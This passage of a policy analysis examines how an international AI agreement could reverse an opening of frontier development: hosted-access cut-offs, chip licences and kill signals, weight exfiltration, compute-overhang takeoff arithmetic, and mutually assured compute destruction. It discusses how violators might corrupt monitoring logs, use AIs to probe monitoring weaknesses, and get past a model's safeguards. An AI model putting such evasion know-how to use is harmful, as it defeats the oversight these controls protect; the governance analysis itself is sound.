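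The critic objects that agreements are supposed to narrow this kind of bargaining. Governments would hesitate to give a rival the power to cripple their economies without first knowing how the two would settle disputes. The critic also doubts that the lack of a dispute procedure was an oversight, since any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice, but would accept a better arrangement if someone proposed one. Even without one, the author argued, open research and mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present, with governments handling disputes case by case.

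The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can detect missiles in the air by radar and knows that the other can too. There is no such signal for AI danger, so governments would depend on experts, who notoriously disagree, and might suspect that a rival was using the danger as a pretext.

The author's reply may fairly defend Plan A against having no agreement at all, but it would not be enough for a staged opening, because if governments simply bargained after an incident, deadlock would leave the permissions in force. The missile comparison is strongest for incidents, where experts must judge what a model might do next. It is weaker for lost access or an oversized training run, which inspectors can establish without a theory of AI risk. Who decides can therefore depend on the event.

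Letting any single party decide, as in the Iran clause, is the fastest method. Scher and colleagues go further and would allow one state to sabotage or attack another's AI hardware on "credible evidence", which the Executive Council would review only afterwards. But the risk of false alarms grows with the number of parties. If ten governments each watched all the developers and any of them could trigger a reclosure, one government could do so by mistake or because of a grudge.

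A named official, like the Secretary-General in the Yugoslav case, could act within hours on a fact that is easy to establish, such as the exclusion of inspectors. One person would face far more pressure when deciding whether an unexplained incident justified closing an industry worth trillions of dollars.

A technical body would understand the evidence better than governments, but governments have rarely let one impose penalties. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the Security Council but cannot impose sanctions. Finke expects governments to resist an expert council for AI too, because they might disagree with it about which dangers matter most or how much risk to accept, and would see its decisions as a loss of sovereignty. Finke suggests giving such a council narrower questions. In a reclosure, experts could decide whether a training run exceeded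 the limit or whether inspectors can still verify a site, and governments could decide how much risk to tolerate.

A court-like panel gives the accused the best hearing but is slow. The car panel in the US–Korea trade agreement would need about six months. Scher and colleagues want a state accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But they set no deadline for the Executive Council's ruling, and the accused may be one of the council's members. A panel would be more useful for deciding whether a suspension should continue than for imposing one.

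For most events, a technical body could suspend a site or a developer on a factual finding, and a panel could hear the appeal while the suspension remained in force. After a grave incident with no known cause, an official could order a short pause for everyone using the suspected method. An accusation against a government is harder, because the accuser may have the only evidence and the accused will not trust any judge. The agreement could let any party demand an inspection that the accused cannot veto, so that no judge would have to weigh secret intelligence. If the accused state refused the inspection, it would lose its permission because it refused, which everyone could see.

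## What could be taken back once AI development has been opened?

A developer that loses its permission must stop training new models, but it still has its chips, existing models and staff who know how to build more. How much of this a reclosure could recover depends on what newcomers received during the opening. The table lists the likely grants, starting with the easiest to withdraw.

| What newcomers received | How governments could take it back | What would remain |
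|---|---|---|
| A licence to train frontier models | Cancel it | Everything built under it |
| Access to the project's models over the internet | Switch it off | Answers and code that users saved |
| Compute in monitored data centres | Shut it down with the host's cooperation, or use force | Chips that inspectors never found |
| Model weights held by one developer | Find and delete every copy | Any copy they missed |
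| Published model weights | No way to do so | Copies on private machines worldwide |
| Algorithms and trained staff | No way to do so | The knowledge |

### Access that ended in one evening

Hosted access, in which users reach a model over the internet but never hold its weights, can end within hours. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and did so that night, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

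Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It restored access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this doubt by writing a power of suspension into every licence.

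The cut-off was quick because one company ran the models and had to obey the government that issued the order. If a newcomer hosted its own model in another country, that country's government would have to act. Anthropic also kept the weights throughout, which made it easy to restore the service. Governments could therefore suspend hosted access on fairly weak evidence, since a mistake would interrupt service for weeks and do little other harm. They could not recover what users had already obtained from the models, including text that could help train a rival model.

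### Chips that inspectors can find

Compute is harder to withdraw because somebody has to go to the data centre or control the chips in it. Plan A is meant to make this possible in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the United States and China would trace existing chips through manufacturers' customer records and move them to licensed data centres. Each side's inspectors could monitor the other's sites, and inspectors at the chip factories would check that new chips also went to licensed data centres.

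The AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that a search would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI research. Nobody has tried such a search, so both numbers are guesses. Hidden chips would matter more after a reclosure, when most of the declared ones had been switched off.

Locating a data centre in another country doesn't give a state control over it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States hosted almost three quarters of all advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Other states could shut those down only with US cooperation or by force, perhaps by disabling them remotely or destroying them. If an opening spread new data centres across many countries, shutting them down would require the cooperation of many more governments.

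### One missing copy

Model weights are only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy that inspectors knew about, nobody could prove that there wasn't another.

Governments have to control weights before anyone copies them. Under Plan A, the weights would stay in data centres where guards would search staff for drives on the way out. Outgoing connections would be so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades.

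If stealing a one-terabyte model had to take 20 years, the whole site could send out only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 260 words of text. A research centre could perhaps work within that limit, but a company with millions of customers could not. The limit is looser for larger models, since a model a thousand times as large would allow a thousand times the traffic. Even so, a site that sold access to the public would probably need other protection against theft.

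A developer might also prepare for a reclosure. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a state planning to break the deal could keep smuggling out weights and research findings so that it would still have them after losing its data centres.

### What publication gives away for good

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or ban a user. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching.

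The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. By this measure, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

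Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at four months for general capability as of May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capability as of October. AISI measured four to seven months on cyber tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

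The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private data but only four to six months behind on public ones, possibly because developers can prepare for public tests. Raschka notes that the true gap may also be wider because companies have unreleased models.

The ability to build sophisticated cyberattacks has already spread in this way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build such attacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, was also strong at building them. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. These researchers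 work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

These lags come from open competition. If an agreement had barred everyone except one project from frontier training, outsiders would presumably be further behind. But once the opening allowed newcomers to publish, the public would keep whatever the newcomers released. A reclosure could restore the project's legal monopoly, but its real lead would be only its lead over the best published model. Shutting large data centres would only briefly stop people from using that model, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

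Drafters would also find it hard to restrict publication in the first place. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to *The state of open source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which favours open models.

Algorithms spread even more easily. Plan A would require companies to publish new ones, including those that the parties then forbid anyone to use. Forethought points out that a state leaving the deal could adopt all the forbidden techniques almost at once.

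People cannot be recalled either, just as the American right to recover nuclear goods does not cover the engineers' knowledge. Kahn reported that after the June order against Anthropic, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. A reclosure would put far more specialists out of work, all on the same day. The international project could hire some of them, giving them a reason not to join a secret project.

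### How much faster a second race could go

Compute that governments can locate is still dangerous if they fail to shut it down. Plan A would pause software progress around 2030 but let the parties keep building data centres. Forethought used the plan's figures to estimate what would happen if the deal then collapsed.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the world's stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fivefold, each year from 2030 to 2033. Over those three years it would grow by 2.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 126, which Forethought rounds to 100.

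From 2033 to 2040, Forethought counts one more year of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude per year and six years at 0.2, the middle of the plan's range of 0.1 to 0.3. The total is 1.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 79, which again rounds to 100. Compute in 2040 would therefore be about 10,000 times its 2030 level.

The other input is how much extra compute would speed up an AI-driven takeoff, in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes this process about five times faster. Two tenfold rises by 2033 would make a takeoff 25 times faster than in 2030 (5 × 5), and four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster (5<sup>4</sup>). A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would then last about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

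The arithmetic is correct, but every input is a guess. *AI 2040* recommends that governments allow these growth rates and does not forecast them. If growth after 2034 were at the bottom of the recommended range, the speed-up in 2040 would be about 240, and at the top it would be about 1,600. The one-year starting length is only an example. Nobody has observed a takeoff or measured how it responds to compute, and the fivefold figure would have to hold over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The table shows the results with smaller effects.

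| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Length of a one-year takeoff if it began in 2033 | Length if it began in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |

Even if each tenfold rise only doubled the speed, a takeoff in 2040 would finish in less than 30 days, the time the Security Council had to vote on Iran's sanctions.

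### Worse off than before the opening

A failed reclosure could leave the world in more danger than if the opening had never happened. Before the opening, one project could start a takeoff. Afterwards, several developers might have enough compute to start one, and each would have reason to hurry if it thought another was about to. They would also have more chips than the project had at the start, and any techniques published since.

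How much this matters depends on how high the risk was to begin with. Forethought gives two extreme cases. If an uncontrolled takeoff was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly add to the risk. But if the risk was only 10 percent because a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff, extra data centres would remove that protection.

However, governments would have had years to learn how to make AI systems safe, so they might enter a second race better prepared. Forethought still thinks Plan A lowers the overall risk of an AI takeover. The overhang is a reason to limit how much newcomers may build until someone has shown that a reclosure works.

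### Whether to add chips or improve software

Forethought's main suggestion is to reverse the plan's order by banning new chip factories and data centres while letting capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, much less spare compute would be available for a race.

The best argument for adding chips instead is that it may allow safer kinds of AI. Developers with less compute may turn to more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Software advances are also more likely to leak to secret projects. Forethought accepts both points but would limit the leaks with better security and methods that work only on large clusters.

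It leans towards software because governments could reverse that choice later. If software turns out to be the riskier route, they can still build data centres, but they would be very reluctant to demolish valuable ones they had already built.

This argument is only partly convincing for a staged opening. Chips are hard to give up politically, but inspectors can at least find them, whereas no one can take back a leaked algorithm. Starting with software therefore keeps options open only if the software stays secret. A single project with tight security could perhaps keep it secret during the exclusive phase, but ten companies in five countries probably could not. Once that many companies are involved, controlled growth in monitored compute might be easier to reverse than software progress.

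### Going back to the old shares

Plan A addresses the overhang partly by setting a baseline to which countries could return. Each country would put some compute into "cold storage". If the deal failed, the newer data centres would be destroyed and the stored chips would remain. Forethought reports that these reserves would match the compute countries had before the deal.

The last column below is an illustration. It assumes that the reserves equal the whole 2030 stock of compute and that compute has grown 10,000-fold since then, so a country can lose almost all its compute even if its share rises.

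| | Share of compute in use, 2040 | Share of stored baseline | Compute kept, as a fraction of what it had in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | about 1 part in 4,400 |
| China | 20% | 8% | 1 part in 25,000 |
| Others | 45% | 12% | about 1 part in 37,500 |

The 80 percent figure roughly matches the Carnegie Endowment's count for 2025, although counting clusters by location may give a different result from counting compute by country.

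All sides might accept this baseline when they signed, since it would only preserve what they had. But by 2040, the United States would have the most reason to agree to it, because it would regain its dominance. China would drop from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it. The other countries would lose the largest part of their share, and Astral Codex Ten describes their role in the plan as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They might reasonably refuse to give up their data centres over a quarrel between two powers.

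The United States would also have reason to complain. It would regain its old share of the hardware but not its old lead, because China would keep the algorithms published during the deal and, Forethought thinks, most likely its progress in chip technology.

Negotiators could let the baseline move as the opening went on. Setting it halfway between the two sets of shares, for example, would leave the United States with 57.5 percent, China with 14 and the others with 28.5. More countries could accept that, but the United States would have to agree in advance to end up with a smaller share than it started with. A return to an exclusive project would be even harder to accept, because newcomers would keep no frontier compute of their own and would depend on their rights in the project.

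### Intelsat's lost monopoly

Governments have before opened up a protected international project, Intelsat, which states founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes it as a model for an AI project and cites it as proof that an international project of this kind can succeed and greatly benefit the United States and its allies.

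Intelsat was never fully protected from competition. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, a member planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat to avoid causing it significant economic harm, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate American systems were in the national interest, and in 1988 the private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite. Members gradually relaxed the test for economic harm, and in 2001 they turned Intelsat into a private company.

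Intelsat's management had opposed the new competitors, but no government seems to have made a serious attempt to restore the old arrangement once those competitors were operating. Governments could in principle have done so by withdrawing the permission a satellite company needs to serve customers in each country. But by then customers had a choice of suppliers, and Intelsat's most powerful member had promoted the competition. Undersea fibre-optic cables were also taking traffic that no satellite monopoly could have won back.

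Intelsat is a weak test of reclosure in one respect, because governments had little reason to reverse competition in satellite communications, which threatened Intelsat's revenue but endangered nobody. An AI accident would give them a much better reason to reverse the opening of AI development. But the case shows that a legally revocable permission can still become permanent because too many people rely on it.

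### Opening revocable things first

A staged opening should therefore begin with what governments can most easily withdraw. Newcomers could first use the project's models over the internet, then adapt them on the project's own computers without receiving the weights. Some could later train models in monitored data centres, with a cap on total compute and the weights kept inside. Private possession of weights would come much later, and publication of weights last, only for models that governments were prepared to see in circulation forever.

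Newcomers would lose a good deal under this order. According to AISI, open weights have the advantage of letting users keep their data to themselves, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. The same properties make it impossible to close access again. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights, so outside scientists would have to work at the project's sites or go without that access.

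Newcomers could also lose access because of other countries' politics. In June 2026 foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight because of an American order they had no part in. A country that ran its hospitals or tax office on the project's models would want better protection, such as a limited list of grounds for suspension and a right of appeal.

The project could make a reclosure less disruptive by keeping older models running. Kahn reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout the cut-off. If newcomers knew they would still have last year's model after a reclosure, they would have less reason to secure a private copy of the newest one.

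## Could chips and data centres enforce a reclosure automatically?

The Iran clause was automatic only in law. The old sanctions applied again without a vote, but every freeze and seizure still depended on a government willing to act. Physically automatic enforcement would go further by stopping the machines whether or not their owners, or their owners' governments, agreed.

AI chips might be able to enforce a reclosure automatically, as sanctions cannot, because a manufacturer can build a lock into them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for changes to chip designs that let outsiders monitor or control AI development. A reclosure clause would have to tie such a lock to the legal procedure, so that the chips lose their permission to run when the treaty deadline passes. Otherwise, the reclosure could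 take legal effect while every data centre kept running.

### Chips that stop by default

A chip with an expiring licence stops or slows down when the licence runs out, and stays that way until it receives a new one. The licence is a digital permission that the issuer signs with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. To reclose frontier AI development, the issuer would only have to stop renewing licences.

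Chips that need periodic renewal to keep running work like the reversed vote in a snapback clause, because they shut down if the people in charge of renewals deadlock. With a remote kill command, a deadlock leaves the chips running, since somebody must first agree to send the command.

How quickly the chips shut down depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last 30 days and expire on staggered dates, half the chips would still be running 15 days after renewals ended. In Forethought's illustration in the previous section, a one-year AI takeoff shrinks to 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040, so a 30-day licence would be too slow in either year. Shorter licences would complete the reclosure sooner, but a brief failure at the issuer could then shut down chips that hospitals and banks rely on.

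A continuing signal is in effect a licence that lasts minutes or seconds. Under Plan A, American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way.

Sending a message every minute weakens the default, however, because no official can approve messages that often. A computer would send them until somebody intervened, so a deadlocked government would leave its rival's chips running, which a snapback clause is meant to prevent. Drafters could avoid this by letting the computer send the signal only under an authorisation that people had to renew every month. Officials could still agree to stop the signal at once, and if they couldn't agree, it would stop when the authorisation expired.

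Somebody also has to hold the key. Engineers can divide it among several governments, so that chips run only if enough of them sign. The table uses invented numbers for five governments, one of which may be the violator. Each government has a 2 percent chance a year of refusing to sign for a bad reason, such as an error or a trade dispute. After a real violation, the violator always signs, and each of the other four has an 80 percent chance of refusing.

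| Signatures needed to keep chips on | Refusals that stop them | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real violation | The same, if one ally always signs too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 9.6% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.4% | 97% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.008% | 82% | 51% |

On these numbers, letting any two governments close the field looks best. It cuts unjustified stops to about one in 260 years and still works if the violator has a loyal friend (Iran had two). The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, but allies would often refuse together, so unjustified stops would be more common than the lower two rows suggest.

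### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A adds a cruder method. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its new ones in Canada, within reach of American forces. This arrangement and the rival-held signals are together called mutually assured compute destruction.

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed, each country could move to seize the other's data centres. He expects that the staff inside would destroy their own chips before leaving, to keep them from the enemy. Neither side would end up with the hardware, and nobody would have fired missiles at Northern Virginia, where many American data centres stand close to Washington. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying the chips would offer an "off-ramp" from a world war.

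Enforcement through siting is not automatic, because someone has to order troops in. Its advantage is that politicians can understand it, whereas they may suspect that a rival has found a way round a lock built into software and chips. Kokotajlo has also heard the opposite complaint, that Americans would never agree to put their data centres in Mongolia, so the AI Futures Project proposed both methods.

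The choice of host countries is open. Kokotajlo thinks several countries would compete for the role because it would give them jobs and, most importantly, leverage, since a host could also shut down the data centres on its territory. Mongolia, for example, might ask for part ownership or to see what the data centres were doing. But a third country is not necessarily neutral. Canada is an American ally, and China might reasonably ask whether the United States, as well as Canada, would have power over its data centres there.

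### What exists in December 2026

Governments can already find out roughly where a chip is, for example by measuring how long a signal takes to travel from a server to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, reported that developers had demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips.

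Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology needed to track chips was already inside Nvidia's, and independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cited two sources who said Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

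The industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. It is consistent with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across sites.

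These rules are in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill was heading into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

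Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause from the committee's version of the bill that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The term is broad enough to cover periodic audits of the buyer's premises as well as location pings. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

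Even the strictest version would only alert the American government that a chip was not where it should be. It would not stop the chip or cover chips that never leave the United States. Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he suggested preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before each one could connect. This would be the nearest thing in American law to the first half of an expiring licence. The other half, a permission that runs out while the chip is working, would need its own provision.

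| Capability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cutting off users of a hosted model | Anthropic did it in one evening in June 2026 |
| Locating a chip to within a region | Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s |
| Mandatory checks on exported chips | In a bill before Congress |
| Monitoring what a rival's data centre computes | One to two years away, by a supporter's estimate |
| A licence to operate a chip | Foster plans a bill |
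| Chips that need a rival's continuing signal | Proposed in Plan A |
| Data centres within a rival's reach | Proposed in Plan A |

The estimate of one to two years comes from Astral Codex Ten, whose writer helped with Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. It applies to data-centre monitoring equipment, which would let each side detect a violation but not stop it. According to the 80,000 Hours episode summary, the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost a further 0.1 to 1 percent. If those figures are even roughly right, cost would not prevent the equipment from being installed.

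Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a large data centre that a rival government could switch off. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean the general technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. They want governments to build it before anyone agrees to use it. Their research agenda lists as open questions how chip controls could sustain a long moratorium and which computers inspectors would have to monitor during one.

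Political resistance will probably keep some computers beyond the reach of automatic enforcement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that workable ways of verifying AI agreements exist, but expects severe resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Armies might accept locks on data centres long before locks on drones.

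Chips already in use are another gap because they have no such lock. If the world's stock of compute grew 126-fold in three years, as the AI Futures Project assumes for 2030 to 2033, and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips would fall to 0.8 percent of the total. But they would still provide as much compute as the whole world had at the start. This is acceptable under Plan A because each country would keep its old level of compute in storage anyway, as an agreed baseline to return to. It would be a bigger problem for an exclusive project, because a reclosure would have to bar newcomers from frontier work altogether.

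### Whether the switch would be fast enough

Forethought doubts that mutual destruction would work, partly because a violation might be detected too late. If detection took several days, a takeoff with 2040 levels of compute might already be over. Even a violator caught halfway would start the next race ahead if it had already copied out its weights. Forethought thinks reliable detection would be especially hard if a cheating state could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that make them refuse such work.

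Under Plan A, research data centres would publish logs of their activity in real time, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public could all examine them. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, where a company could do as it liked for weeks between visits, or auditors could mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research.

Published logs would probably help people notice a suspicious project sooner if it is carried out in the open. They help less in the case Forethought has in mind, where the violator has corrupted the monitoring and the logs are false. They also leave out the data centres that serve customers, which would stay private under the plan. Somebody still has to decide whether the logged activity is a violation.

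Forethought also worries that a violator might not lose its data centres quickly, because it could disable the locks in its chips in advance and have troops ready to defend the sites. Forethought would therefore forbid each country from having any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres.

Plan A offers a partial answer, which is for staff to destroy their own chips on exit from the deal so that the attacker need not win a battle. This seems plausible when a deal collapses in a general quarrel and both sides expect to lose their sites. It is less plausible when a government is deliberately rushing to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), because a government days from success would tell its staff to hold out for as long as they could.

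Siting data centres also becomes harder with more than two powers. Forethought asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up. Those near China would be out of America's reach, so the United States would have to trust its main rival to destroy them, and Europe and China could break the deal together. A shared key works better here because every power can hold part of the key to every chip, whereas a data centre cannot be close to every power. The drawback, as in the table above, is that the more governments that can stop the chips, the more often one of them will do so without good reason.

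A signal that switches off chips would not disable the factories that make them. A country that lost its data centres but kept its chip factories could rebuild, and if it also had billions of robots, it could build more factories. Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the other side could also destroy. Forethought estimates that carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy.

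### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

The name "mutually assured compute destruction" recalls mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would strike back. Forethought mainly objects that the logic is backwards.

In the nuclear case, the threat of retaliation deters an attack. Russia does not bomb American cities because the United States would bomb Russian ones, and an American president who had already lost those cities would have little left to protect by holding back. In the compute case, the threat has to deter a secret training programme, which leaves the other side's data centres untouched. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep them and join the race. The fear of retaliation that keeps the peace between nuclear powers therefore protects the side that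 cheats. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the result a stalemate, in which each side can act only if it is willing to be destroyed in turn.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that China regards the disaster it expects from American cheating as ten times as bad as losing its own data centres. Destroying them makes sense only if it puts the chance of disaster above 10 percent. If the Americans have already copied out their weights, so that destruction would remove only half the danger, the threshold rises to 20 percent. As China's economy comes to rely on AI, the disaster may seem only four times as bad as losing the data centres, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. The threat would therefore weaken as the compute overhang made it more necessary.

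With agreed reserves, neither country would lose everything. But the reserves would favour the United States, which starts out ahead, so China would have less reason to carry out the threat. The threat would therefore deter the United States less than it would deter China.

Forethought also expects domestic pressure against enforcement, because voters and companies would suffer certain and immediate losses. Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove export controls on its chips, and far more companies would lobby against the destruction of most of the economy. A new president might also not share the fears that led to the deal.

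Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would do huge damage, and sees this as desirable because a government should do it only to prevent something worse. He also concedes that the threat could fail. An American president who is keen on AI, and can cite some real safety progress, might let companies begin an unrestricted takeoff. Other governments, half persuaded, might be "too chicken" to wreck the world economy over a risk that probably won't come true, and hope for the best. Kokotajlo still prefers this to no deal, because the world would have had several extra years to study the problem, and governments that were truly terrified would have acted.

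That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but the deterrent is then only as good as the governments' judgement, and Kokotajlo says his biggest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He would also be happy with Forethought's alternative of banning new data centres. The follow-up list *Additional research for Plan A* adds that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than the existing plan. Destroying the compute would also mean a smaller loss, since there would be less of it.

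A staged opening could avoid part of the dilemma because its switch need not be mutual. The international project, or the governments behind it, could hold keys to the newcomers' chips while the newcomers held none to the project's. A reclosure would then leave the project's own compute running. Those governments would still lose whatever services the newcomers provided, but not their whole AI industry. Newcomers would dislike this arrangement. They would be most likely to accept it at the outset, as a condition of being allowed to build at all, and the locks would have to be in the chips from the first day.

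### Quarrels about something else

A government that can switch off a rival's computers might do so over a tariff or a border dispute. Kokotajlo wants to rule this out because it would give the major powers far too much control over everyone else. To prevent it, Plan A relies on the fact that the government would lose its own data centres too, which no government would accept to win an argument about trade.

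This protection works only as long as using the switch is ruinous. Withholding a signal for an afternoon would be far less drastic than sending troops into Mongolia, and the chips would work again afterwards. A reversible switch is therefore a more credible threat against a real violation, but also more tempting to use in an unrelated dispute. A government might not need to use it at all, since hinting at it during trade talks could be enough.

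Under Plan A, events other than cheating could also end the deal and set off the destruction. Kokotajlo includes a war over Taiwan among them, because two hostile powers with vast amounts of new compute would be dangerous whoever had started the quarrel. Drafters of a reclosure clause could set narrower conditions by requiring two or more key-holders to refuse, as in the table, and a stated reason from a fixed list. They could also let the chips resume by default after a few days unless a technical body confirmed the reason, though deadlock would then favour the violator again.

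### Leaving the decision to AI

Forethought suggests that the parties could guard against hesitation by handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows. These systems would be programmed to bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval.

The argument for automatic enforcement is strong on its own terms. A system that acts within minutes could keep up with a takeoff that lasts hours. It would also remove the violator's best hope, that the other side will back down. If both governments knew that neither could call off the response, neither would gain much by testing it, and the system might never have to act.

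But an automatic response would depend entirely on the detector. In the invented example in the section on triggers, a single check on 20 developers produced a false alarm about once every two and a half years. People can investigate a false alarm before they respond, but an automatic bombing would leave no time for that, and the other country's system might treat it as an attack and retaliate.

Timing is also a problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons only around 2040, once people were very sure that the systems were aligned. Until then, the systems would stay in guarded data centres because they might not be aligned. But the overhang would build up throughout the 2030s, so governments would most need a fast automatic response during years when, under the plan's assumptions, they could not trust an AI to provide it.

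Automating only the reversible step would be safer. When an alarm went off, a fairly simple program could withhold the signal that research data centres need to keep running for 24 hours, while leaving those that serve customers running. A false alarm would delay research by a day. If the alarm was correct and the locks held, the suspect training run would already be stopped while officials took a day to decide on a longer closure. Officials would also make any decision to destroy hardware.

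## Would states comply with a reclosure?

Locks in chips might stop a data centre without its owner's consent, but governments would still have to install the locks, withhold the signals and shut down whatever the locks did not cover. An accused state would have to stop and admit inspectors, and other governments would have to start a procedure that hurt their own economies. Newcomers that had broken no rules would have to give up their permissions. The international project would have to take back its monopoly without abusing it.

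Nobody has tried a reclosure, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from theories of why states keep treaties, a formal model of AI agreements, tabletop exercises, and the recent conduct of the United States and China.

### The accused state

*On Compliance* (1993), by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms they can accept, they save effort by following a settled rule, and their officials feel some duty to obey it. The Chayeses thought deliberate cheating was rare and attributed most breaches to unclear wording, governments' lack of means to do what they had promised, and the time that large changes take. They mostly recommended clarifying the rules and helping struggling states comply, with little use of sanctions.

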